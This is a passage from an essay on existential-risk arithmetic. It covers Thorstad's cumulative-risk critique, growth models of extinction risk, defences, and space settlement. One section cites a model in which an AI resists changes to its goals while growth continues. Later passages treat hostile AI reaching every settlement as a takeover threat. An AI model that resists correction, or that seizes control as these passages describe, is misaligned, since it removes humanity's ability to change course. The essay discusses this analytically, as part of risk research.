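Even if defences got ahead for a while, the danger could return. Thorstad's argument about cumulative risk shows how hard it is to survive for long. He criticises a calculation by Bostrom, who imagines a future in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about $10^{16}$ lives in all. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives.

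Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this seemingly tiny reduction applies to the total risk over ten million centuries. It is possible only if humanity's chance of surviving the whole period is at least one in 100 million. If the risk *r* is the same in every century, it can then be no higher than about 1.84 in a million, the solution to $(1-r)^{10{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-8}$. Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, a small error that doesn't affect his point. The correct figure is about 90,000 times lower than Ord's one in six.

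That is for a very poor chance of survival. For an even chance, the risk would have to be far lower still:

| Time to survive | Constant risk per century for an even chance | Constant risk per century for a 1 in 100 million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.7% | 17% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 14,400 | 0.18% |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 14.4 million | 1 in 543,000 |

To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a total extinction risk about 1,400 times lower than Ord's estimate for natural hazards alone, so people would have to deal with asteroids and volcanoes as well as their own inventions. An even chance of lasting a million years, about as long as a typical species, would require a total risk only slightly below that estimate.

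A temporary lull in the risk does little to help. If the risk dropped to zero for 10,000 years and then returned to 1% per century, the lull would add only 10,000 years to humanity's median lifetime, which is negligible compared with a billion years. Thorstad also doubts that anything people do today could hold the risk down in the distant future, since they can affect this century and perhaps a few later ones much more easily than the millionth.

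Removing one danger also achieves less when others remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modelled a $250 billion programme that cuts biological risk by 1%, and assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. In their most favourable case, the programme saves a year of human life for about 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century to the same case, the cost rises to about $50, 400 times as much, because something else would probably kill everyone much sooner, so preventing a pandemic would save far fewer future lives.

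### The two-stage reply

Thorstad's required rate is an average, so it doesn't show how the risk is distributed over time. An even chance of surviving ten million centuries allows a total risk of 0.69 across them. Humanity could face nearly all of that risk in the next few centuries and almost none afterwards. Someone who expects this pattern would learn little from asking whether one in 14 million is a believable risk for a typical century.

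Dan Keys made this objection in the discussion of Eevee and Thorstad (2023), *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, an online version of the argument. In his example, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the next billion. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% would be enough to raise the chance of lasting the whole billion years by one in 100 million, without lowering the risk in any distant century.

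The chance that humanity survives for a very long time is roughly the chance that it ever reaches a lasting safe state, multiplied by the chance that the state then holds. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% per century, the chance of surviving a billion years would be less than 1 in $10^{43{,}000}$. If humanity instead had a 1% chance of reaching a state safe enough to last that long, its chance of surviving a billion years would be about 1%.

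Thorstad replied that treating a constant rate as an average works well only if the risk varies little between centuries. He also pointed out that an average can make the future look too valuable when the danger comes early. Two futures may have the same chance of reaching the billionth year, but fewer people will live, on average, in the one where extinction is more likely to come early. His main reply was that someone who expects the rate to decline has to say why, given that technology drives the risk and is advancing quickly. He wrote that putting a probability on a safe future does not help, because "assignments of probability are not arguments".

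Thorstad is right that the probability of a lasting fall in risk needs support, but even a small probability is enough for the people who rely on it. Joe Benton gave only a one-in-20 chance to a model with ten dangerous centuries followed by a much safer era, and still found that a small reduction in risk today would be extremely valuable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all, and a 10% chance that humanity, if saved from one catastrophe, would escape all the others before achieving it. Together these give a 1% chance of reaching near-zero risk. One would have to be almost certain that no lasting safe state will ever arrive to think very long survival as unlikely as a constant rate of risk implies. Thorstad's finding that the arguments for a fall are inconclusive does not come close to justifying that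 certainty.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years. This seems sensible, although we cannot tell from ignorance alone whether the chance of reaching safety is 10% or 0.1%. Settling on a figure also requires further assumptions. One commenter on *Contra Thorstad* noted that the case then depends on a powerful technology being able to remove all other risks, which people who do not believe in superintelligence have little reason to accept.

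Under the two-stage reply, the safe state would also still need the minute rate of risk that Thorstad describes. If a million people could each destroy humanity, it would have an even chance of lasting a billion years only if each person's chance of destroying it in any year were below about one in 1.4 quadrillion. No improvement in human character could plausibly achieve that. A safe state would need defences that almost never fail or a way to keep such power from nearly everyone, and either would have to keep working as people invented new things.

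## Whether growing wealth and better technology would lower the rate

Defences that almost never fail would be expensive, and somebody would have to be willing to pay for them. Some economists think growth would provide both the money and the willingness to spend it. Poor people may reasonably accept danger to get richer, but rich people gain less from a little extra consumption and lose more by dying, so they spend more on staying alive. If whole societies behave this way, the extinction rate could rise as technology advances and then fall as people grow wealthy.

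Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for income inequality. Others have since looked for the same pattern in pollution, which may worsen as a country industrialises and then ease once its people can afford clean air. *High risk, low reward* notes that most people think this effect is too slow to prevent serious environmental harm, though it may be fast enough to prevent the most extreme warming.

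### Aschenbrenner's model and Thorstad's objections

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to human survival. Aschenbrenner (2020) divides the workforce between making consumer goods, *C*, and making safety, *H*:

$$C_t = A_t^{\alpha}L_{ct}, \qquad H_t = B_t^{\alpha}L_{ht}, \qquad \delta_t = \bar\delta\, C_t^{\epsilon}H_t^{-\beta}$$

*A* and *B* are the technologies of the two sectors, and the *L* terms are their workers. The extinction rate, $\delta_t$, rises with consumption and falls with safety, and ε and β set how strongly. If both equal 1 and the share of workers in safety goes from 1% to 10%, safety output rises tenfold while consumption drops by only 9%, so the rate falls to about an eleventh of what it was. A society can't keep shifting workers into safety for long, because it runs out of workers to transfer. After that, the rate keeps falling only if safety technology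 keeps improving.

Aschenbrenner shows that under a range of conditions, the best allocation of workers and research drives the rate towards zero fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of lasting billions of years. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, he concludes that a world that stopped growing would be stuck at a high level of risk. But in a 2019 draft, he accepted that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research yields less and less.

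Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a fall in the rate, but he doubts that consumption drives the risk. People who think the danger is high mostly fear AI and engineered pathogens, which depend on what people know how to build. Doubling the world's supply of bread and housing would not make a virus easier to design. Replacing consumption with technology as the source of risk would not automatically restore the result, since technology contributes to both sectors in the model.

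He also doubts that wealth can always buy safety. More workers with today's tools could stockpile food against an asteroid impact, but they could not stop a large asteroid. That would take research into deflection technology, which could also be used to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. The most dangerous impacts happen about once every 15 million years, so even a perfect deflection system would do net harm if the yearly chance of an equally deadly misuse were higher than 1 in 15 million.

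Thorstad's remaining objection is that real societies do not allocate resources in the best way. Safety from extinction is a global public good. Every country benefits from it regardless of who pays, so each would prefer that others pay. Short election cycles and ordinary biases make countries neglect it further.

### Why freezing technology does not bring safety

Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model with technology as the source of risk. Their simplest version, from 2024, leaves out policy. The rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*, and is always above zero. If technology stops advancing for good, the rate stays where it is, and the risk keeps accumulating until existential catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

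One thought experiment imagines the world being reset to 1924. The rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough resets a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

If technology keeps advancing, its speed matters because it determines how long people spend at each dangerous level. Writing $\dot A$ for the speed of progress, the cumulative risk is

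$$\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Suppose humanity faces an extinction risk of 0.2% a year while it passes through a certain range of technology levels. Passing through in 50 years adds 0.1 to the cumulative risk, the sum of the annual risks, while doing so in 25 years adds only 0.05. Faster progress raises the risk in the near future if the next levels are more dangerous, but it lowers the cumulative risk over all time, provided that total is finite. If the total is infinite, humanity eventually goes extinct with or without a temporary acceleration.

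The proof is sound, but it assumes that only technology changes the rate. Without new inventions, governments could still dismantle warheads, settle disputes and install existing safety equipment. If they kept doing so, the rate could fall fast enough for humanity to survive.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which faster growth is fatal. Suppose the danger of any given technology falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows like $t^{0.5}$, the rate falls like $t^{-1.5}$ and humanity may survive forever. If technology grows like $t^{1.5}$, the rate falls only like $t^{-0.5}$, and catastrophe is certain. So whether faster growth helps depends on whether better technology itself improves safety, or whether people need time to learn to live with their inventions.

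The time horizon also matters. A reader in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that if the present risk is low and a high peak lies ahead, perhaps from advanced AI, stopping growth might be better than continuing it. Suppose the present risk is 0.01% a year, and growing through the peak would give a 37% chance of reaching permanent safety. If growth stopped and the risk stayed at 0.01% a year, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and its chance of survival would not fall to 37% for 10,000 years. The same reader also suggested spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

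### Paying for safety

Nothing in that version explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the risk:

$$C_t = A_t x_t, \qquad \delta_t = \bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}x_t^{\beta}$$

- $\delta_t$ is the rate of human-caused existential catastrophe at time *t*, and $\bar\delta$ is a constant that sets its overall size.
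- $A_t$ is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume.
- $x_t$ is the share of that maximum they do consume, from 0 to 1. The rest goes on safety, or people forgo it because of bans on dangerous products.
- α is the percentage by which the rate rises when technology advances by 1%.
- β is the percentage by which the rate falls when people cut *x* by 1%.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people respond, which answers Thorstad's complaint about consumption. His worry about safety research remains, because they assume that β is greater than α. Under that assumption, people can always lower the rate by holding their consumption steady and putting all the extra resources that technology provides into safety. If β were no greater than α, only an endless fall in consumption could prevent catastrophe.

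Whether the planner wants enough safety depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of $2^{\gamma}$. If γ is 1, each doubling adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

On the best path, the planner gains exactly as much from the last bit of consumption as the extra risk costs. A 1% rise in consumption is worth $C^{1-\gamma}$, in units of 1%. It also raises the rate by β%, which costs βδ*v*, where *v* is the value the planner places on humanity's future. Setting the two equal gives

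$$\delta = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v}$$

If γ is greater than 1, *v* has a ceiling, so the rate falls exponentially as consumption grows exponentially, and the total risk is finite. If γ is exactly 1, $C^{1-\gamma}$ stays at 1 while *v* grows linearly, so the rate falls like 1/*t*, too slowly for the total risk to be finite. If γ is less than 1, the appeal of consumption grows as fast as the value of survival, and the rate settles at a constant level. Survival is therefore possible only if γ is greater than 1.

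The planner needs no special concern for distant generations. In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner discount future wellbeing by 2% a year and set γ to 1.5, in line with standard estimates. Technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2. They choose the remaining values so that the rate is about 0.1% a year today, the Stern Review's figure, and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of long-run survival is then about 65%. If γ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the rate would settle at 0.5% a year, giving humanity a half-life of about 140 years.

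Solving the equations with their values gives roughly this path. The last column shows what would happen if technology stopped advancing today and the rate stayed at its present level.

| Years from now | Rate per year | Share of possible consumption given up | Consumption relative to today | Chance of surviving until then | Chance if technology froze today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | 0% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
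| 25 | 0.18% | 0% | 1.6 | 97% | 97% |
| 75 | 0.14% | 46% | 2.4 | 89% | 92% |
| 125 | 0.11% | 71% | 3.5 | 84% | 87% |
| 325 | 0.04% | 97.5% | 17 | 73% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | over 99.99% | 3,600 | 66% | 34% |

The rate falls much more slowly than the phrase "time of perils" suggests. It returns to today's level a century after the peak and drops below 1% per century nearly 700 years from now. More than half of the total risk lies over 125 years ahead. For about the first 275 years, the frozen world is more likely to survive, so someone who cares mainly about their grandchildren could accept the model and still prefer the frozen world.

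Within 75 years, the planner also gives up nearly half of what people could consume, and eventually almost all of it, although people still get richer. No government has come close to this for any purpose except war. In the simulation, safety spending stays at zero until the peak, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner say a small change to the equations would make it start earlier without affecting the long run.

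Slow growth is not enough in this model. If technology grew like a power of time, $t^k$, instead of exponentially, *k* would have to exceed 5 for survival to be possible with the simulation's values. A sudden ten-year jump in technology today would raise the chance of long-run survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Thorstad's public-goods objection has a much larger effect on the numbers. Suppose 20 equal countries each set their own policy and count only the harm to their own people. With the other values unchanged, the rate would peak about 130 years from now instead of 25, at about 1.6% a year. The chance of long-run survival would drop from 65% to about 2%. The rate would still eventually fall, but humanity would probably be extinct by then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that severe policy failures could weaken or reverse their result, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott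 Thornley arguing that real policy is far from optimal.

Trammell has since told the research group Epoch AI that new products could make people less willing to pay for safety as they grow richer. More of the same goods would leave people satisfied, but AI might invent something so enjoyable that they would accept a higher chance of disaster to have it now. He thinks this effect has generally been outweighed in the past. If it became dominant, γ would no longer describe how people value safety, and the main reason to expect the rate to fall would disappear.

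### When the danger comes from new experiments

The risk may come from inventing a technology rather than from having one, as with Bostrom's urn. The economist Charles Jones modelled this in 2016 as a game of Russian roulette, in which each advance carries some chance of killing everyone and the world is safe between advances.

If each doubling of technology carries a 1% risk, ten doublings carry a total risk of 9.6%, whether they take 350 years at 2% growth or 175 years at 4%. Faster growth makes the risk arrive sooner but doesn't change the total. Only stopping technological progress would limit it. The planner in Jones's model eventually stops if γ is greater than 1, because people become rich enough that another advance isn't worth the risk. Jones later applied similar reasoning to AI. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, he found that even enormous wealth might not justify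 the risk, but that people might accept more of it if AI could lengthen their lives.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this case by letting the rate depend on the speed of progress as well:

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}\dot A_t^{\,\zeta}x_t^{\beta}$$

The new exponent, ζ (zeta), measures how much more dangerous it is to run experiments at the same time than one after another. Jones's model is the case where ζ is 1 and α is −1. If ζ is greater than 1, rushing makes each advance riskier, and faster growth raises the total risk unless people respond. If ζ is less than 1, faster growth lowers the total risk.

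The threshold changes once the planner has begun spending on safety. Faster growth then lowers the total risk if ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values for β and γ. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety, and in this model that spending protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens works this way because one system covers all the laboratories in a city, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their equation exaggerates the benefit.

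In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate would minimise total risk. They criticise earlier work for assuming that a world without growth would be perfectly safe. They find that once some risky technology exists, the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes their qualification that the safest rate can be finite if rushing makes experiments disproportionately dangerous.

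A simple case shows how far this could go. Let existing technology add a fixed risk *s* each year, let experiments add $cg^2$ at growth rate *g*, and suppose the world will be safe once it has crossed some fixed stretch of technology. The crossing takes a time proportional to 1/*g*, so the total risk is proportional to

$$\frac{s}{g} + cg$$

Total risk is lowest when $g = \sqrt{s/c}$, the growth rate at which existing technology and experiments add the same risk each year. If existing technology adds 0.1% a year and experiments at 2% growth also add 0.1%, then 2% is the safest rate. If experiments at 2% growth add 0.9%, the safest rate is 0.67%. Anyone who thinks most of today's danger comes from rushing to build new things, as many people believe about AI, could therefore accept this argument against stopping and still want much slower growth.

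### When nobody can respond

All these models assume that people who want more safety can have it. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner drop that assumption in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect advanced AI to take over the world's most important decisions, partly because firms that keep slow human managers would lose to firms that don't. After that, people could no longer interfere.

Economic growth driven by an AI is harmless if the AI's goals match human wellbeing and it can still correct them as circumstances change. But an AI may start with good goals and then resist any change to them. It could keep expanding the economy while a side effect built up, such as a pollutant whose danger took decades to appear. Being very rich and desperate for safety would not protect the people affected.

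Growiec and Prettner expect a fully automated economy to grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically increased by 20 to 30% a year. If the extinction rate started at one in a million a year and rose in proportion to consumption, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 480 years at 2% growth, but only about 60 years at 20% growth.

| Model | Assumption that produces the result | Effect of faster growth |
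|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2020 | Consumption drives risk, and society moves workers into safety | Raises risk at first, then lowers it |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk | Technology drives risk, γ is greater than 1, and policy is the best available | Lowers total risk |
| Jones, 2016 | Each advance carries a fixed risk, and the world is safe in between | None, unless growth stops |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025 | Existing technology is risky, and rushing may add to the danger | Lowers total risk up to some speed |
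| *The Economics of p(doom)*, uncorrectable AI | Growth has harmful side effects, and nobody can change course | Raises risk |

Most of the disagreement is about whether people will be able and willing to respond to danger. Growth mostly helps if they respond well, but wealth alone does not protect them.

### Particular defences

The models treat safety as a single product, but real defences differ in what they protect against and in how much the knowledge behind them also helps an attacker. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all of science. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of such selective progress could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

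A defence also has to keep improving. If it cut the rate by 90% and the rate then stayed constant, extinction would still be certain eventually. Three of the defences that Shulman expects to reduce the risk have very different prospects.

If infections double every three days, an outbreak found a month earlier is about 1,000 times smaller. But an attacker can study the detection system and might choose a disease that spreads for months before anyone falls ill. Biological knowledge that helps defenders recognise a dangerous pathogen can also help someone design one.

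Physical barriers such as air filters and sealed suits are more promising. They block particles regardless of their genes, so redesigning the pathogen helps an attacker much less, and better filters are of little use as weapons. If each infected person would otherwise infect five others, barriers that stop more than 80% of transmission would make the outbreak shrink. Protecting a few communities well could be enough to prevent extinction. Those communities would still need food, which is a serious weakness against something like mirror bacteria that might also attack crops. The protection lasts only as long as people maintain the equipment, perhaps through centuries without an outbreak.

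Being able to grow food with little sunlight could save billions of lives after a nuclear war, and would also help after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. It would do much less to lower the risk of extinction, because nearly three billion people survive even in the more pessimistic famine model. The superforecasters attributed only about 7% of total extinction risk to nuclear war, and the experts about 9%, so eliminating that risk completely would lower the total only slightly.

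Food stores cannot be used as weapons, but a country that could feed itself through a nuclear winter would lose one reason not to start a nuclear war, the fear of famine at home. Helping neutral countries survive avoids most of this problem. The ability to keep producing food gives more lasting protection than stockpiles, which run out and which governments tend to let shrink in quiet times.

Local production of fertiliser, medicines and spare parts would free a town from depending on factories on another continent. This would speed recovery from almost any disaster, but it matters less for extinction, since many isolated farmers and fishermen already live without long supply chains. Local production is also the defence that helps attackers most. A machine that makes medicines might also make poisons, and a local DNA synthesiser could let someone produce a virus without placing an order that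 a supplier would check. Spreading tools for growing food and repairing pumps looks safe, but spreading general-purpose biology equipment could easily add more risk than it removes.

### Evidence that could decide between the models

Evidence about γ is the easiest to get. Economists estimate the value of a year of life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner set it at about four times a person's yearly consumption today. If consumption doubles, that ratio should rise to about 6.5 if γ is 1.5, but only to 4.7 if γ is 1, and it should hardly change if γ is 0.8. Researchers could test which value fits by comparing richer and poorer countries, without waiting 35 years for consumption to double.

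Spending would show whether governments act on what people want. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. Even so, their model implies that the share must rise steeply within a few decades. Health care is the nearest precedent, and the evidence there is mixed. Trammell told Epoch AI that people spend a larger share of their income on medicine as they get richer, but that this share has recently fallen slightly in the United States and other advanced countries.

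Accident records could help measure ζ. If laboratories or AI companies have more accidents per project when they race one another, rushing is dangerous in itself, and the safest growth rate is lower. If the number doesn't change, Jones's model fits better.

Researchers could test defences by running regular exercises in which one team designs a simulated pathogen attack and another tries to detect and contain it, both using the latest tools. If the defenders did better each year, that would support the assumption that β is greater than α, at least for pathogens. If new tools kept helping the attackers more than the defenders, wealth alone would not make people safe, however much they were willing to spend.

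## Whether settling space would lower the rate

Humanity could survive the failure of defences on Earth if some people lived elsewhere. *High risk, low reward* quotes Sagan's view that every surviving civilisation is "obliged to become spacefaring" for "the most practical reason imaginable: staying alive".

The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends the idea at length in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He calls the Earth's biosphere a single system and adds that "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity". He cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a 1 in 100 million chance of ending humanity each year. At that rate, people who stayed on Earth would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving the billion years or so for which it will remain habitable. But the risk over the next century is only one in a million, so asteroids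 are not a reason to settle space soon.

Ćirković also argues that distance would slow the spread of a disaster. If nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for trouble that began in another star system. In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) adds that an advanced colony could help after a lesser disaster that left survivors on Earth living as hunter-gatherers.

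### The arithmetic of spare worlds

Suppose three settlements each face a one-in-six risk of destruction per century, and the risks are independent. The chance of losing all three in the same century is 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 216. If survivors always rebuilt the lost settlements before the next century began, humanity's half-life would be about 15,000 years, compared with 380 for a single settlement.

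Most of that gain comes from the rebuilding. If nobody replaced lost settlements, the three would fail one by one, and the last would survive about 1,000 years on average, compared with 550 for a single settlement. Even the last of a hundred would survive only about 2,800 years.

If lost settlements were rebuilt, humanity could survive indefinitely without settling many worlds. In the comments on the online post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025), Ord pointed out that the number of settlements needs to grow only logarithmically over time. For example, humanity might have one settlement for the first century, two for the next two centuries, three for the next four, and so on. If each settlement had a one in six risk of being lost each century, humanity's chance of never losing them all in the same century would be about 77%.

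All of this assumes that no single disaster can reach every settlement. The last column of this table adds a 1 in 10 risk per century of a disaster that would destroy all the settlements together.

| Settlements | Risk of losing all in a century, if independent | Risk with the common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 25% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.46% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 60 million | just over 10% |

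The total stays above 10% no matter how many settlements there are. People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about whether settling space is worthwhile, because they have different views on which disasters would spread between settlements.

Ord thinks that misaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. If his 10% AI risk works that way and the remaining 7.4% risk applies to each settlement independently, a second settlement reduces the total from 16.7% to 10.5%, and a third reduces it only to 10.04%. If engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30, also reached everyone, no number of settlements could reduce the total below 13%.

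### How far each disaster could reach

Stone sorts hazards by how far they could spread. This table does the same for the main ones.

| Hazard | Likely reach | What might protect a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions | One planet | Being on another planet |
| Nuclear war | One planet, unless other settlements join in | Distance and neutrality |
| Exploding stars | One star system or several neighbouring ones | Living around distant stars |
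| Engineered disease | Anywhere that infected people or cargo arrive | Quarantine |
| Hostile AI | Anywhere it can send signals or spacecraft | Cutting off contact, or strong defences |

A settlement on Mars would give good protection against the first two. Stone thinks it would be very difficult to fire nuclear missiles at every planet, moon and space station where people lived.

Disease is harder to classify. The trip to Mars takes more than six months with present spacecraft, so most infections would become obvious on the way, but a disease designed to stay hidden for years might not. A sealed settlement that grew its own food could also escape something like mirror bacteria, as long as no ship brought them. Distance would be less of an obstacle to a hostile AI, because radio signals reach Mars in minutes.

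Thorstad accepts that settlement would greatly reduce natural risk, but natural risk is a tiny share of the total. He thinks settlement might also help with climate change, a risk Ord puts at only 1 in 1,000 this century. He is more doubtful about the larger dangers. He finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth but not deal with a few Martian colonists, or that people who could design a pandemic to kill everyone on Earth could not get it to another planet.

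Thorstad does not discuss nuclear war here, though a Mars settlement might well escape it. But including it changes little, because the tournament's forecasters attributed little of the total extinction risk to nuclear war.

Thorstad agrees that settlements around distant stars might be much safer, but he objects that they are many millennia away, while the argument he is answering depends on the danger ending soon. A longer version of Stone's post cites a Metaculus forecast with a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission, and a one-in-four chance that it launches after 2500. At 1% of the speed of light, the voyage to the nearest star would take more than 400 years. Scientific American's *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?* describes centuries of preparation that depend on first creating a sustainable civilisation on Earth. If that is right, people would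 have to make the Earth much safer before they could settle other star systems, so interstellar settlement could not end the present danger.

How much the delay matters depends on the kind of risk. Humanity's chance of lasting another 2,000 years is under 3% if the risk stays at one in six per century, but about 19% if the AI risk occurs only once and the remaining 7.4% recurs each century. Someone who holds the second view can reasonably hope that humanity will reach other stars, though it would first have to survive 20 dangerous centuries.

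### Settlements that hide

In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Matthew Rendall says he thinks that settlements much closer to Earth could escape even a hostile AI, because dangerous information needs someone to receive it. Some groups would move to another planet to get away from the rest of humanity, for religious or moral reasons or because they feared this kind of disaster. They might refuse all contact and use their own AI to block incoming messages, or they might give up modern technology. Rendall admits that some messages would get through, since even totalitarian states could not stop people from listening to foreign radio. But if there were enough settlements, only a few would have to succeed in keeping the messages out.

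A reader objected that a hostile AI would not need a receiver, because it could send a machine to kill the settlers. This would be far easier than sending a colony, and today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall replied that the AI would need strange motives to attack hermits so far away, and that settlers who saw the attack coming would have time to prepare.

The reader answered that the same reasoning applies on Earth. An AI with no interest in isolated people on Pluto might not bother to kill isolated islanders either, in which case humanity would survive without any space settlements. An AI that wanted all the available matter for its computers would have a reason to attack both.

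Hiding in space therefore helps only against an AI that would kill everyone on Earth but leave distant settlements alone. Such an AI is possible. It might, for example, make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its industry but have no use for Pluto. But the fate of every hidden settlement would depend on that AI's aims. If each of ten settlements had an independent 10% chance of escaping, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did, but if they all escaped or died together, the chance would be only 10%.

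Rendall does not conclude that people ought to settle space. He grants that doing so might create dangers worse than those it removes.

### War between worlds

In a passage that Rendall quotes, the political scientist Daniel Deudney compares a settled Solar System to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". The settlements would be small, and the weapons powerful enough to destroy them completely. He suggests that giant lasers might one day strike across the inner Solar System about as quickly as a ballistic missile crosses the Earth, though he accepts that greater distances would eventually prevent such fast attacks.

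Phil (now Émile) Torres expects conflict on a larger scale. Torres thinks people who settled different worlds would evolve into different species with their own religions and politics. No government could keep order among them, because messages and police would take too long to arrive. Each civilisation would fear the others, as Thomas Hobbes thought people would without a state, and they would often fight.

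In a 2019 reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars, because an attacker would have to move and supply a force across light years while the defenders stayed at home. He adds that attackers would have little to gain, since defenders could destroy their resources before losing them and the galaxy would have billions of undefended stars to exploit instead.

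Torres also imagines weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and that the stars would take at least tens of millions of years to disperse. These are good reasons to set aside a weapon that scatters stars, but an enemy could kill a galaxy's inhabitants without moving its stars.

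His other replies are weaker. He expects future minds, perhaps running on computers, to leave behind the aggression that evolution gave humans. But fear and competition for power can also cause wars, and nobody knows how such minds would behave. His objection that Torres treats all distances alike is stronger. Messages take minutes or hours within the Solar System and would take years between neighbouring stars, a delay that ancient empires also had to cope with. Delays of thousands of years would arise only in a civilisation spread across the galaxy.

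The risk of conflict also depends on distance. Rendall argues that worlds with little contact, like Bolivia and Bhutan, would have little to fight about. But a Mars settlement would be close enough to Earth for disputes to arise, and fragile enough for one attack to destroy it. Deudney's warning therefore applies best to the settlements people could build soonest. It depends more on politics than on unknown physics, since a hydrogen bomb would be enough to destroy such a settlement.

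### Disasters that could cross a galaxy

Stone is more worried about settling too many worlds than about settling the first few. His post lists ten hazards that might destroy a civilisation of any size. One is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local materials and attacks every inhabited system. Another is vacuum decay, in which a small region of space falls into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying all matter it reaches. Settlers could not outrun it. Dan Keys noted in the discussion that two ships leaving in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light would separate at only about 94% of light speed, so light from one could still reach the other.

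For each hazard, Stone guesses the chance that it is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation. His guesses are 100% and 75% for self-replicating machines, 50% and 100% for vacuum decay, and 100% and 80% for artificial superintelligence. If the ten hazards were independent, the chance that at least one was both possible and fatal would be 99.6%.

Much of that confidence comes from his belief that attackers would beat defenders in space. Lukas Finnveden, another reader, thought defenders were more likely to win. A distant attacker would have to aim a very narrow beam or a fast projectile, and the target could avoid either by moving unpredictably. Even if defenders can stop machines, superintelligences and aliens, the six hazards that depend on unproven physics still give a 71% chance that at least one is real and fatal.

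That 71% also depends heavily on disputed inputs. Finnveden pointed out that the survey behind Stone's 50% for vacuum decay gave a much lower chance that anyone could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything that physics permits. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of $10^{100}$ kilograms, which physics can describe but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about $10^{53}$ kilograms. Stone also says that about 1% would be a conservative figure for the most speculative physics. Using 1% for each of five hazards and an illustrative 5% for a vacuum decay that someone could trigger lowers the 71% to about 9%.

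If even one of these hazards is real, though, every new settlement adds another place where it could start, just as every extra person able to end civilisation adds risk on Earth. Ord built a simple model of the trade-off. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet, and survivors can resettle the planets they lose. With *n* planets, the risk per century is roughly

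$$0.1^n + \frac{n}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The risk of extinction is about 10% per century with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about 7 in a million, which gives a half-life of roughly ten million years. After that, each new planet adds more risk than it removes, and with a million planets the risk is 63%.

The best number of planets hardly depends on the size of the galactic risk. Making that risk ten times smaller raises the best number only from six to seven, because each extra planet cuts the local risk tenfold. Sagan and Stone could therefore both be right, since a handful of worlds could be much safer than one, and a million could be much more dangerous.

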